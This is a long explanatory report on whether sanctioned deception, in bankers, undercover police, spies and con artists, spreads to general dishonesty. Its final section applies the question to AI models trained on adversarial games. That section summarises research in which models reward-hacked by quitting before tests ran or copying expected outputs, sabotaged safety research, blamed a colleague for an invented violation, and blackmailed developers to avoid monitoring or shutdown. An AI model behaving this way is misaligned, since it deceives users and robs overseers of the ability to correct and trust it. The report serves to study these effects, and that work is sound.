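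The existing reminder studies can't show whether practising bluffing creates a norm confined to the role or makes people less honest more generally, because their participants had already chosen their occupations and nobody had tested their honesty beforehand. Suppose people who hadn't practised bluffing misreported 10% of losing tosses, whether they had been thinking about bargaining or leisure. If people who had practised misreported 20% after thinking about bargaining but 10% after thinking about leisure, practice would have created a norm confined to the role. If they misreported 20% in both conditions, practice would have made them less honest more generally.

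### Before the first job

Maréchal told Nature's news service that the key question about finance is whether its culture makes employees more dishonest or whether more dishonest people choose to work there. Researchers can answer the second part by testing people before they enter the industry. Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2023) measured the social preferences of business and economics students, such as willingness to cooperate, and followed their early careers for more than six years.

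The research began in 2013 with 265 students at Goethe University in Frankfurt, according to ECONtribute, a research cluster that includes two of the researchers. Students eager to work in finance behaved in a substantially less trustworthy way and were less willing to cooperate than other students. The least trustworthy were also more likely to end up working in the industry.

Banking jobs can't have caused a difference that existed before the students took them. Researchers who first tested these people at 35 could easily have attributed the difference to years in finance. But the students may already have absorbed some of the industry's values through internships or courses, so the study does not rule out every influence of finance.

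Trustworthiness is also not quite the same as honesty. Economists usually measure it by how much money people return to a partner who entrusted it to them, and someone can keep the money without lying. This may be one reason Gill and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the honesty of the control group at Cohn and colleagues' bank. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that unusually honest people may have chosen banking in the country where that bank operated, which would be selection in the opposite direction.

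Early career records show who enters an occupation, but researchers would have to repeat the original test several years later to find out what the work does to them. Suppose future bankers returned 30% of a partner's money as students and others returned 40%. If the figures after five years were 25% and 40%, the initial 10-point gap would be due to selection and the extra 5 points could be an effect of the work. As in the ideal study, researchers would also have to include the people who dropped out, here those who left finance.

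## Interviews and case records of undercover officers, spies and con artists

An undercover police officer may spend months or years under a false name, deceiving the same people every day on a supervisor's orders, whereas the bankers in the reminder experiments thought about their work for only a few minutes before tossing a coin. If long practice at permitted deception makes people less honest elsewhere, undercover officers should be among the people most likely to show it. Researchers can't randomly assign people to this work, so the evidence comes from interviews, surveys, psychiatric assessments, disciplinary records and sworn testimony.

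This evidence covers four outcomes: stress, confusion about identity, misconduct, and lying to people outside the job. Only the last is spillover into everyday dishonesty, although some misconduct also involves deception. An officer who can't sleep after an operation, or who still answers to a cover name, may be honest in everyday life. Most researchers have measured stress and confusion about identity. A few have looked at misconduct, and hardly any have asked how often officers lie off duty.

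### Six studies of stress

*Mental Health Issues in Undercover Police Officers* (2025), a systematic review, found six eligible studies among 365 records. The studies came from the United States, Britain, New Zealand and Canada, and most sampled volunteers or officers who were easy to reach. One study met 19 of the 22 items on a checklist for clear reporting, and the others met 12 to 14.

The reviewers searched for terms such as "trauma", "drug" and "alcohol", and accepted only studies that dealt with mental health symptoms, so a survey of how often officers lied to their friends would not have qualified. This partly explains why the review has no findings on everyday honesty.

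In the largest of the six studies, Love, Vinson and Kaufmann surveyed 254 current undercover officers, 239 former ones and 578 officers who had never worked undercover. The former undercover officers reported the most mental health symptoms and the current ones the fewest. The choice of comparison group therefore matters a great deal, because comparing only current undercover officers with those who had never worked undercover might have made the work look good for mental health.

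Selection could explain the current officers' good results, if police forces choose resilient people and those who struggle leave. The former officers' symptoms may be delayed effects of the work, or may be the reason some of them stopped. A survey of current officers would also miss those who began lying to their supervisors, if they soon lost their undercover posts.

Farkas (1986), in *Stress in Undercover Policing*, surveyed 82 current and former undercover officers whom the Honolulu police had used between 1969 and 1981. The officers answered 121 questions about stress before, during and after the assignment. According to the systematic review, 44% had been overly suspicious of others while undercover and 19.5% afterwards. Symptoms were most closely linked to the isolation of being unable to talk about the assignment and to major changes in marriages and other close relationships.

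Farkas's "before" figures rely on memory because the officers described all three periods in one survey. An officer whose marriage failed during an assignment may remember himself as calmer beforehand than he was. Another of the six studies, by the psychologist Michel Girodo, comes closer to a baseline because it included agents who had not yet started undercover work. These agents had lower symptom scores than those who were working undercover or had finished. But the agents at each stage were apparently different people, so the study can't show how anyone changed.

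### When the false identity returns

Pogrebin and Poole (1993), in *VICE ISN'T NICE*, interviewed 40 current and former undercover officers from three federal agencies and eight police departments around Denver. They concluded that habits and attitudes from undercover work often had "spillover effects" on relations with family and friends. They use the term more broadly than this report does. It would also cover an officer whose learned distrust of everyone ruined a friendship, even if the officer told no lies.

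According to the systematic review, some of the officers described something closer to spillover. They said that taking on a deceptive criminal identity at work left them practically unable to resume their ordinary identity when off duty. This directly challenges Carr's claim that people leave the rules of the game at the office. But it concerns the officers' sense of identity, and an officer can keep acting like a drug dealer at home without deceiving his family, who know he isn't one.

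In *Undercover Policing*, the psychiatrist Macleod (1995) reports on 37 New Zealand officers. They were randomly selected, which makes the sample less open to bias than a group of volunteers. Macleod assessed them within days of their operations ending and again over the next two years. According to the systematic review, 59% had no trouble returning to normal life and 24% recovered after counselling. Macleod reports major psychological or psychiatric after-effects in 16% of agents between 1985 and 1991. These percentages match 22, nine and six of the 37 officers.

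Of those six, one had post-traumatic stress disorder and one had major depression. The other four had serious difficulty regaining their former identity and way of life as police officers. Macleod used no standard psychological tests, so the results depend on one clinician's judgement. He did not report dishonesty as an after-effect, but a psychiatrist looking for illness might not have asked about it.

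Macleod's account also includes evidence about emotional adaptation. When their operations ended, all the officers acknowledged that they had betrayed their criminal friends, and sadness was one of the main reactions. Months of daily deception had evidently not made them indifferent to the people they deceived. But they may have felt little during the operations, and some of the sadness could have come from losing friends and an exciting job.

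### Two thirds of 48 trainees

The most detailed study of returning false identities is an experiment, *Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents* (Girodo, Deck and Morrison, 2002), which followed 48 federal police officers through three weeks of undercover field exercises. Half trained as operators, who actively played a false identity, and half as coverpersons, who concealed themselves more passively. One class used hypnosis to picture an alternative self, and the other used ordinary imagination. The officers reported when their own false identity appeared outside the exercises and when they saw colleagues acting out theirs.

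HuffPost UK's *Sleeping With the Enemy*, an article on the psychology of undercover work, reports that 66% of trainees on a three-week course enacted their false identity outside an operational context. The article doesn't specify whether the trainees or their colleagues reported this. Either way, trainees may have stayed in character over dinner to practise or as a joke. There was also no comparison group that took an equally intense course without a false identity.

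Girodo and colleagues expected operators to report more uncontrolled reappearances than coverpersons, but the operators did not. If active deception caused the problem, operators should have been more affected, because they did more of it. However, the test was not very sensitive, because with 24 people in each role and an overall rate of about two thirds, only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more would have been distinguishable from chance.

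Reappearances were more common among officers who had changed their physical appearance and among those who scored high on the Dissociative Experiences Scale, a questionnaire about feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings. Colleagues also noticed more reappearances in officers who had done exercises to imagine their undercover self. This suggests that immersion in a character, which is absent when a poker player bluffs under his own name, matters more than the number of lies told.

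Other research fits this explanation. HuffPost UK describes a study by Lynda Baker of policewomen who posed as prostitutes to arrest clients. The women showed little sign of confusion about who they were, and such officers tend to find the role disgusting. In Curran's interviews with five former officers, which the systematic review includes, one woman treated her undercover character as a separate person and could switch it off. Another officer, a man who had modelled his character on a bully he knew, had come to believe he was a drug addict and no longer knew who he was.

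### Discipline and drugs

Misconduct is closer to everyday dishonesty, and police forces keep records of it. Farkas found that the 68 former undercover officers still working for the Honolulu police had not committed more disciplinary offences in any category than officers without undercover experience, although Farkas had expected them to. The systematic review describes the comparison group as matched, which makes this one of the few controlled findings on how people who have deceived for a living behave.

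The main weakness is that Farkas could compare only people who still had their jobs. If the worst offenders had resigned or been dismissed, the officers who remained would look better than the original group. Disciplinary files also record only what supervisors discover, and people trained to deceive may be good at avoiding discovery. The sample was small too. If 20% of a comparison group of the same size had committed a particular offence, the figure for the former undercover officers would have needed to reach about 35% for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

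Girodo (1991), in *Drug Corruption in Undercover Agents*, found that agents who had done more undercover work had more drug, alcohol and disciplinary problems. The risk of drug corruption was also related to poor impulse control, neuroticism or a desire for new sensations. Agents who saw themselves as disciplined were at lower risk, even though they had the appetite for risk the work requires.

The two findings could both be right if problems develop only after many assignments. Farkas compared officers with some undercover experience to officers with none, while Girodo compared agents with more experience to agents with less. Alternatively, people who enjoy risk may volunteer for more assignments, which would produce Girodo's result without the work changing anyone. Girodo suggests that traits and environment combine, so that some traits lead to misconduct only when the environment provides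 an opportunity.

Undercover work also involves much more than deception. Officers who infiltrate drug gangs face danger, lose contact with friends, drink with criminals and handle drugs and cash. Any of these could lead to drug use or rule-breaking. Poker players share few of these conditions, so even if undercover work increases misconduct, bluffing may not.

Police surveillance teams would make a useful comparison group because they work in secret but mostly watch their targets instead of befriending them. *Skolnick Goes Undercover* (2025), a study based on observing such a team, describes good surveillance officers as disciplined, loyal and above all circumspect. If, hypothetically, 10% of ordinary officers, 18% of surveillance officers and 20% of undercover officers made false expense claims, secrecy and the conditions that go with it could account for about 8 of the 10 points between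 ordinary and undercover officers. The other 2 points might come from face-to-face deception.

### Lies the job requires at home

Undercover officers deceive people outside the operation because the job often requires it. One woman Curran interviewed hid her covert work from her family by repeatedly telling them she did paperwork, though they expected the truth. These lies still count as sanctioned deception under the definitions used here, because the need for secrecy extends to the officer's home. The permission therefore covers more people than the targets of the investigation, and she would have told these lies even if the work had no effect on her honesty.

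*Lies, True Lies, and Conscious Deception* (2008), an article on deception by police, says that officers may deceive in certain circumstances but must otherwise be trustworthy, partly because judges often believe them over civilians. To look for spillover at home, researchers would have to ask about lies that don't protect an operation. For example, an officer who says "I was doing paperwork" after meeting a drug dealer is following instructions, but if he says it after losing $500 at a casino, he is using a permitted lie for a private purpose.

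An undercover officer would find it especially easy to lie at home, because his partner is already used to unexplained absences and has learned not to ask questions. He could therefore lie more because he has a ready excuse, without feeling less guilty or seeing himself differently. An interviewer who asked only whether officers had lied to their families couldn't tell whether the lies came from secrecy the job required, opportunity or a change in character.

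### Deceptive relationships in Britain

The best-documented abuse of undercover work was by British police officers who spied on political groups. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026), 139 officers infiltrated mainly left-wing groups over more than four decades. Some used their false identities to start sexual relationships with women who did not know they were police. The government set up the Undercover Policing Inquiry in 2015 to investigate. In August 2026, prosecutors were reviewing evidence about alleged wrongdoing by twelve former officers.

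The Inquiry's first report covered the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police, from 1968 to 1982. According to the Centre for Women's Justice's summary, *Undercover Police Inquiry first interim report* (2023), six officers had sexual relationships with at least 13 women in those years, and such relationships were a "perennial feature" of the unit until it closed in 2008.

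The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* describes an internal police report, probably written in 2014 or 2015, that listed 24 allegations against 19 officers. The Inquiry has identified seven more officers. If all 26 were among the 139, nearly one in five had such a relationship, and this is a minimum because new cases are still emerging. A campaign group representing the women estimates that 60 or more were deceived.

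Whether this is spillover depends on where the permitted role ended. The officers deceived the women under the same false names, in the same groups and during the same deployments as the rest of their work. The police acknowledged in an internal report that the officers did so partly to strengthen their cover and partly for their own gratification. This looks more like misuse of a permitted role than dishonesty spreading to a new setting. It also resembles escalation, since officers ordered to gain activists' trust went on to deceive some of them far more deeply. It would be clear spillover if an officer deceived a woman he met on holiday, where he had no cover to protect.

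Power and opportunity are another explanation. In *Police Crime*, Kassem (2023) interviewed 26 British police officers about police fraud and corruption and found that abuse of authority for sexual gain was the most common form of corruption. The study covered policing in general, so such abuse doesn't require undercover deception, but 26 interviews can't show whether it is more common among undercover officers.

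### Excuses given under oath

*‘Policing by deception’* (2025) analyses how four former members of the Special Demonstration Squad accounted for themselves at the Inquiry. Three admitted to relationships with women in the groups they infiltrated, and the fourth denied having one. The article identifies three forms of moral disengagement:

- Officers presented the deception as serving a good cause. Asked about a relationship with a woman in the party he had infiltrated, one replied that he had considered the party subversive and had acted for the good of the nation.
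- They used mild language. One called his relationship an affair and said that affairs were generally wrong, as if he had betrayed only his marriage.
- They compared themselves with worse offenders. The same man contrasted his conduct with that of another officer in the unit.

He also said he had believed nobody would ever find out, so nobody would get hurt. This excuse relies on the secrecy his job provided. An employee who pads an expense claim could easily reason the same way, but a poker player could not, because his opponents know he bluffs.

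The first of these excuses fits Bok's worry that a good reason for one lie will come to cover others. The officer used his reason for infiltrating the party to justify a relationship that it did not obviously require. But he gave this explanation more than thirty years after the events, in public, with his reputation at stake. He may have arrived at it only after the relationship began, a problem shared by the laboratory experiment that measured excuses after people had begun to cheat. The analysis also covers only men accused of such relationships. If officers who never had one justified their work in the same terms, the excuses would not explain why some officers had relationships and others did not.

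The unit's culture makes it harder to identify why an individual officer behaved as he did. The Metropolitan Police told the Inquiry that the unit had wrongly tolerated misconduct to keep its work secret. An officer might have learned from colleagues that deceitful relationships were acceptable, rather than having his standards weakened by years of lying. The Inquiry's chair, Sir John Mitting, declined in its *Tranche 1 Interim Report* to draw general conclusions about how the unit's officers and managers regarded such relationships.

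Detectives who don't work undercover also bend rules in similar ways. Loyens (2014, *Rule bending by morally disengaged detectives*) observed police detectives and argued that they sometimes consider bending a rule when following it would threaten something else they value. Moral disengagement among undercover officers could therefore come from policing in general.

### Denials years later

The clearest unsanctioned lies in the Inquiry's records came long after the deployments. One officer spied on an animal rights group and a socialist party from 1998 to 2005. He denied having had any sexual relationships when police investigators asked him in 2013, and again in a written statement to the Inquiry in 2022. The Justice Gap reports that he admitted to one relationship in July 2026, after a member of the public had recognised a connection and the Inquiry had learned of it.

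By 2013 no operation required him to lie, and the investigators were entitled to the truth. But he was hiding something that could disgrace him, and people with no training in deception do that too. His lies were also about his undercover work, like those of a detective who deceives a suspect and then lies in court about the same case, so they are not evidence that he lied about his taxes or to his friends.

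Another officer from the same unit, who had also lived under a false identity, chose instead to disclose what the police wanted to keep secret. Special Branch Files' *The lack of mental health support for undercover officers* describes how the officer, Francis, retired with post-traumatic stress disorder and became a whistleblower. He claimed publicly that his superiors had told him to find damaging information about the family of Stephen Lawrence, a murder victim. His claims helped bring about the Inquiry.

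### Spies

Spies also deceive on orders, often for longer and in greater secrecy, so they are even harder to study. The few cases in HuffPost UK's article are about identity. An Israeli agent who infiltrated a group in Syria became confused about his real name after a few years. Clifton James, an actor whom British intelligence hired to impersonate General Montgomery in the Second World War, complained that the general's personality kept returning after the operation.

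The same article describes two FBI agents who broke the law. One, who had spent two and a half years undercover, was arrested for shoplifting. He admitted adopting his undercover character in places that had nothing to do with his work, but couldn't explain why. The other, after 15 years in various undercover roles, was charged with attempted murder, and his defence was that an alternative personality had taken over.

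Shoplifting is the kind of everyday dishonesty that spillover would predict, and this agent connected it with his false identity. But after his arrest he had a strong reason to do so, because psychological damage is a better excuse for theft than greed. Cases like these reach researchers because something went wrong. An agent who came home and didn't steal would not have appeared in the article, so the cases can't show how common such problems are.

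Memoirs may understate spillover. A former spy who claims to have lied only at work may be right, but readers have only the word of a trained deceiver, who may also want to reassure their family. Independent accounts from spouses and friends, collected before and after a posting, would be more useful.

Intelligence agencies sometimes deceive bodies that are entitled to the truth. Lawless (2026), in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, reports that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in sworn testimony that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a man accused of abusing his partner was one of its informants. In fact, an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that the man was an informant. A tribunal found that MI5 had repeatedly given "a false account".

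MI5's false evidence was deception outside the permitted role, because courts rely on sworn evidence from the security service. But it involved an organisation protecting its secrets and reputation. The people who prepare evidence for a court may never have lived under a false name, so we can learn little from the case about how doing so affects a person. Their false account was also about MI5's own work, just as the British officer's denials were about his deployment.

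### Con artists

Con artists are a poor test of permitted deception because nobody permits what they do. Most also choose the work, so a swindler who cheats on his taxes may have been dishonest before his first swindle. Their criminal records could still help show whether people who practise one kind of deception for years move on to other kinds of dishonesty.

Criminologists call it specialisation when offenders repeat the same type of crime more often than chance would predict. Suppose 100 people convicted of fraud are later convicted again, 40 of them for fraud. If fraud makes up 10% of repeat convictions among offenders in general, we would expect 10 by chance. The excess is 30 out of a possible 90, so specialisation is 33%. On this scale, 0% means no preference for fraud and 100% means that fraudsters commit only fraud.

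A high score would suggest that even unpermitted deception can stay within one kind of activity, as it did in the typing experiment in which few people both cheated and lied. But it could also reflect opportunity. Kassem's interviews covered frauds such as selling confidential police data, which officers can commit only because their job gives them access to the data. Similarly, someone who knows how to sell fake investments may keep doing it because it pays better than burglary.

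A low score would not demonstrate spillover either, since the same lack of restraint could lead a person to both fraud and theft. Criminal records also omit most everyday dishonesty. A con artist convicted only of selling fake investments counts as a perfect specialist, even if he lies to his wife every day.

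## What the human findings imply for AI models trained on adversarial games

Researchers usually study undercover officers and poker players only after those people have chosen to deceive for a living, but they can measure an AI model's honesty both before and after training it on a game that rewards deception. Developers already train models on adversarial games, in which one player's gain is another's loss and misleading the opponent can help a player win. A model that learns to mislead opponents may also mislead its users. The test of spillover for the poker player was an expense claim, and a similar test for a model might be whether it honestly answers a customer's question about a faulty product.

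### How a game changes a model

A language model writes one word at a time, and billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how probable each word is. In reinforcement learning, the model plays many games, a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the text from the better games more probable. Suppose a model plays the same weak poker hand eight times. It bluffs and wins twice, scoring +1 each time, and loses the other six games, scoring −1 each time. One common method subtracts the average score (−0.5) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (0.87), which gives each win a value of 1.7 and each loss a value of −0.6. The update then makes everything the model wrote in the two wins more probable and everything it wrote in the six losses less probable. After many updates, bluffing can become the model's usual response to a weak hand.

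The scoring rule rewards winning, whether or not the model lies, so training makes bluffing more common only where it helps the model win. Training reinforces an honest remark in a winning game as much as a bluff. But the same weights also produce the model's answers to everything else, so training on a game could affect honesty outside it.

### Human mechanisms and their counterparts

Nobody has established that AI models have a counterpart to emotional adaptation, and even in people, Garrett and colleagues' brain scans are uncertain evidence for it. Game training might weaken a model's tendency to be honest, but that would not show that a feeling had faded. Repetition also works differently, because each lie may change a person a little, while bluffing changes a model's weights only if the model is being trained.

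Practice might make lying easier for a person, but it can't do this for a model in the same way, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whether the word is true or false. The counterpart in a model is greater skill, since practice can make its lies more successful. As with people, greater skill at lying doesn't imply greater willingness to lie.

Self-image has a closer counterpart in AI models. A model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of character, and further training makes one of them, usually a helpful assistant, its default persona. Training on bad behaviour might strengthen a different persona, which would then also shape the model's answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona".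 Strengthening the pattern made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it improved the answers of versions trained on bad behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found that training four other models on bad behaviour strengthened patterns related to deception and manipulation. Adjusting a single pattern could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Both teams changed the patterns directly, which is stronger evidence of cause than any study has provided for self-image in people.

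Role norms correspond to the framing of a task, meaning the instructions and other text around it. Framing can change how much a model deceives, even without training. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which AI agents announced their next move and then acted. Their actions contradicted 44% of their announcements when the instructions did not permit lying, and 65% when they did. Some of these contradictions may have been changes of plan, but that should apply under both sets of instructions. In a bidding contest in *Evolving Deception* (2026), permission to deceive raised the density of deception in GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not win it more contracts.

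Selection effects largely disappear, because researchers can test one model before and after training and train an identical copy on something else. Researchers can reintroduce these effects when they choose which training runs and saved versions of a model to report. The moral compensation that Ferguson and colleagues studied has no obvious counterpart in AI models.

### How much of the change is shared

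The dispute over spillover in models is about how much of the change that training makes inside the game also applies outside it. A simple way to express this is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose a model deceives 1.8% of the time in every setting, which is log-odds of −4. Game training adds 6 to the log-odds inside the game, bringing them to 2, or 88%. The table shows how often the model would deceive in other settings if some of that increase carried over.

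| Share of the change that applies elsewhere | Log-odds elsewhere | Deception elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| A tenth | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| Half | −1.0 | 27% |
| All | 2.0 | 88% |

The increase also depends on how often the model already deceives. If it does so 27% of the time, the same shared change of 0.6 would raise the rate to 40%, an increase of 13 percentage points instead of 1.4.

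With about 1,900 test conversations with each version, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting even the small increase from 1.8% to 3.2%. That is a large sample for a psychology laboratory but easy to collect from a model. However, thousands of conversations with one trained model show only the result of one training run. Another run with different random choices could turn out differently, so researchers need to repeat the training as well as the test.

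### Narrow training that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a case in which the shared part was large. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment, which trained models on answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

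The models in that experiment learned by imitating written answers, which contain much more information than the score at the end of a game. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested reinforcement learning, rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. In many of these areas, the model became broadly misaligned, which suggests that a simple score can be enough to cause broad changes. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to another persona, such as a "bad boy".

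Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured honesty more directly with MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to mislead. On one part of the test, a Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct maths and 34.3 after training on incorrect maths. For correct and incorrect medical advice, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. But on another part of MASK, incorrect maths had the opposite effect. On a separate test, the model's overall deception rate was 26.9% before any of this training, 34.5% after training on seriously wrong medical advice and 26.8% after training on seriously insecure code. Training on flawed material can therefore make a model less honest, but the effect depends on the material and the test.

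Reward hacking is closer to a game, because the model wins by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, it may make a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to do this through reinforcement learning went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main finding with a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. The model could pass by quitting before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs into its program.

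The researchers then placed the model in unrelated situations. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by inventing a legal violation and blaming a human colleague. In another, it could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system to monitor it. Misalignment rose only in the training runs in which the model learned to cheat. The researchers averaged ten measures of misalignment for each of these runs, and the averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.36, so a single run would be weak evidence.

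When Wang and colleagues trained a model to reward-hack on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but it did not become broadly misaligned. Tests for extreme views or violent advice could miss this kind of spillover.

All of this training taught models to behave in ways that users had not agreed to. The users wanted secure code and correct medical advice, whereas poker players expect their opponents to bluff. These results show that spillover can happen in models, but not that permitted deception causes it.

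### Giving permission during training

Inoculation prompting comes closest to separating the effects of sanctioned and unsanctioned practice. Researchers tell a model during training that the unwanted behaviour is requested or allowed, so that the behaviour spreads less to other settings. They can train two groups of models on identical answers and change only the instruction, which they can't do when studying people's careers.

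*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with harmless habits. GPT-4.1, trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, picked up both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction had accounted for the Spanish, so the model did not adopt it as a general habit.

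They then applied the method to three datasets that had caused emergent misalignment: insecure code, Taylor and colleagues' 2025 collection of reward hacks, and a set of unpopular tastes in art and music. Adding a suitable instruction during training greatly reduced the misalignment, although the models still showed the narrow behaviour afterwards. A similar instruction that did not mention the flaws in the code had no such benefit, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself.

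Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four other settings in a separate paper with the same main title. In one, they trained a model on programs that passed a visible test but failed on other inputs. If the training instructions asked for such programs, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than a model trained without those instructions. In another, telling a model to "behave as if" a user's maths solution was correct reduced later flattery much more than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct.

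Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. In the log-odds example, suppose the instruction alone raises deception in the game from −4 to 1, or 73%. Training then has to add only 1, instead of 6, to reach the same 88%. If half of that change is shared, deception elsewhere rises from 1.8% to 2.9%, instead of to 27%. Consistent with this account, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that most strongly produced the behaviour before training were generally the most protective, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

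The same could apply to a bluffing game. A model that already knows the rules of poker may bluff as soon as it sees them, which would leave training less to change. The rules would then limit spillover for a reason unrelated to consent or moral approval. One of Tan and colleagues' most effective instructions was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which gives the model no permission. For models, it may matter whether the context explains the behaviour, rather than whether anyone has allowed it.

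The evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. Jose and Stastny told some models that passing the tests was their only goal and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models cheated, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. However, in an earlier replication, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such instructions.

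Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission beforehand. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even in debates and when questioned about its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad character. A model that describes bluffing as legitimate may therefore still become less honest after practising it.

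### Cues that bring the behaviour back

If a model learns that deception belongs to one setting, anything that resembles that setting might bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment after such training. In the new experiment, GPT-4.1 also gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers put the same questions inside a message about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code showed no such increase, and GPT-4o showed very little (0.3%).

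Another of their experiments is closer to permitted deception. The researchers told a model to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and everything else truthfully, and trained it on 6,000 examples of such answers. The examples contained no code or medical advice, so lying on request was the only bad behaviour in the data. After GPT-4.1 was trained on lies it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the original instruction, even though that instruction asked for truth on everything but trivia. The figure was 21.6% when the lies came from another model. The GPT-4.1 trained on its own lies gave no misaligned answers when the instruction was replaced with a harmless one to give obvious answers, or with one to give right answers.

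The difference between the last two figures matters for games because a model playing them also learns from text it has produced itself. Learning from its own text may reduce spillover, but not reliably, since a Qwen model did not benefit in the same way. The researchers also measured harmful or unethical answers in general, and did not report how often the trained models lied without being asked to.

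Mixing honest conversations into a model's training doesn't necessarily stop deception from spreading beyond the games. This mixing is the nearest equivalent to a poker player spending most of the day with people who expect the truth. Dubiński and colleagues tested this approach with insecure code. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When they asked it to format its answers like code, the rate was 25%. They also mixed normal recipes with poisonous ones that always contained fish. The model answered "I feel bored on a road trip" safely but gave misaligned replies 8.7% of the time when the trip was for fishing.

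These results resemble the effect Cohn and colleagues looked for when they reminded bankers of their jobs, except that the cues here need not refer to a role. A model trained on poker might be honest when a user asks about the weather but less honest in a price negotiation, which, like poker, involves bids, opponents and hidden information. Developers who tested it only on ordinary questions would miss the difference.

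### Training that stays narrow

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict how far a behaviour will spread. They trained 120 models on four behaviours, including reward hacking and a habit of mentioning goblins, under 15 different instructions. The goblin habit came from a real case at OpenAI, where it was rewarded under a "nerdy" persona and then appeared in other conversations. The researchers measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training instruction minus its average rate under other instructions. In the log-odds example, narrowness would be about 85 percentage points if a tenth of the change were shared and 61 if half were.

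Before training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each instruction changed the model's internal activity from its default persona. The larger the change, the less the trained habit later spread, with average correlations of 0.72 for one type of model and 0.59 for the other. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while one learned under a more unusual persona was more likely to stay with that persona. The study did not test deceptive games, but if the pattern holds for them, a model that practises deception as a clearly defined werewolf should carry less of it into ordinary conversations than one that practises as a helpful assistant. This is close to Carr's view that people follow different standards in different roles.

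Earlier training can weaken the separation. When the researchers first trained a model without any special instruction, behaviours it later learned under other instructions spread further. They could limit the spread by penalising departures from the model's usual persona, which cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% across the instructions they tested, while the model kept its gains in accuracy.

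*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similarly clean separation in two small Qwen models. They exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time when the training instruction was present, and almost never without it. The reported comparison covers only these two conditions, so a partly similar instruction might still have brought the behaviour back.

Training in good behaviour can also have narrow effects. In earlier tests, models in fictional dilemmas had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training Anthropic's Claude models directly on similar cases improved their results on this kind of test but not in separate audits. Yet training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a different task, reduced its own misconduct on the test to about zero. How far a lesson spreads therefore depends on more than how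 closely the training resembles the test. A model trained on an adversarial game could learn a tactic for that game or a more general lesson about how to treat other people.

Some broad effects are also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in a model. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after 10,000 such examples, a model still gave misaligned answers to questions that resembled code, though only 0.41% of the time.

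### Contests for customers and votes

Few experiments have trained models in contests where deception could help them win, and even fewer have then tested their honesty in another setting. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winner. Another AI model checked 1,024 messages of each kind for false or harmful content.

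Training generally made the messages more successful, and harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. The percentage increases make the changes look larger than they were. For one model, a 57% rise in misleading sales pitches was an increase from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about nine pitches to 15. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The model's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is stronger evidence of a real change, but the other model's fell from about 80 to 57.

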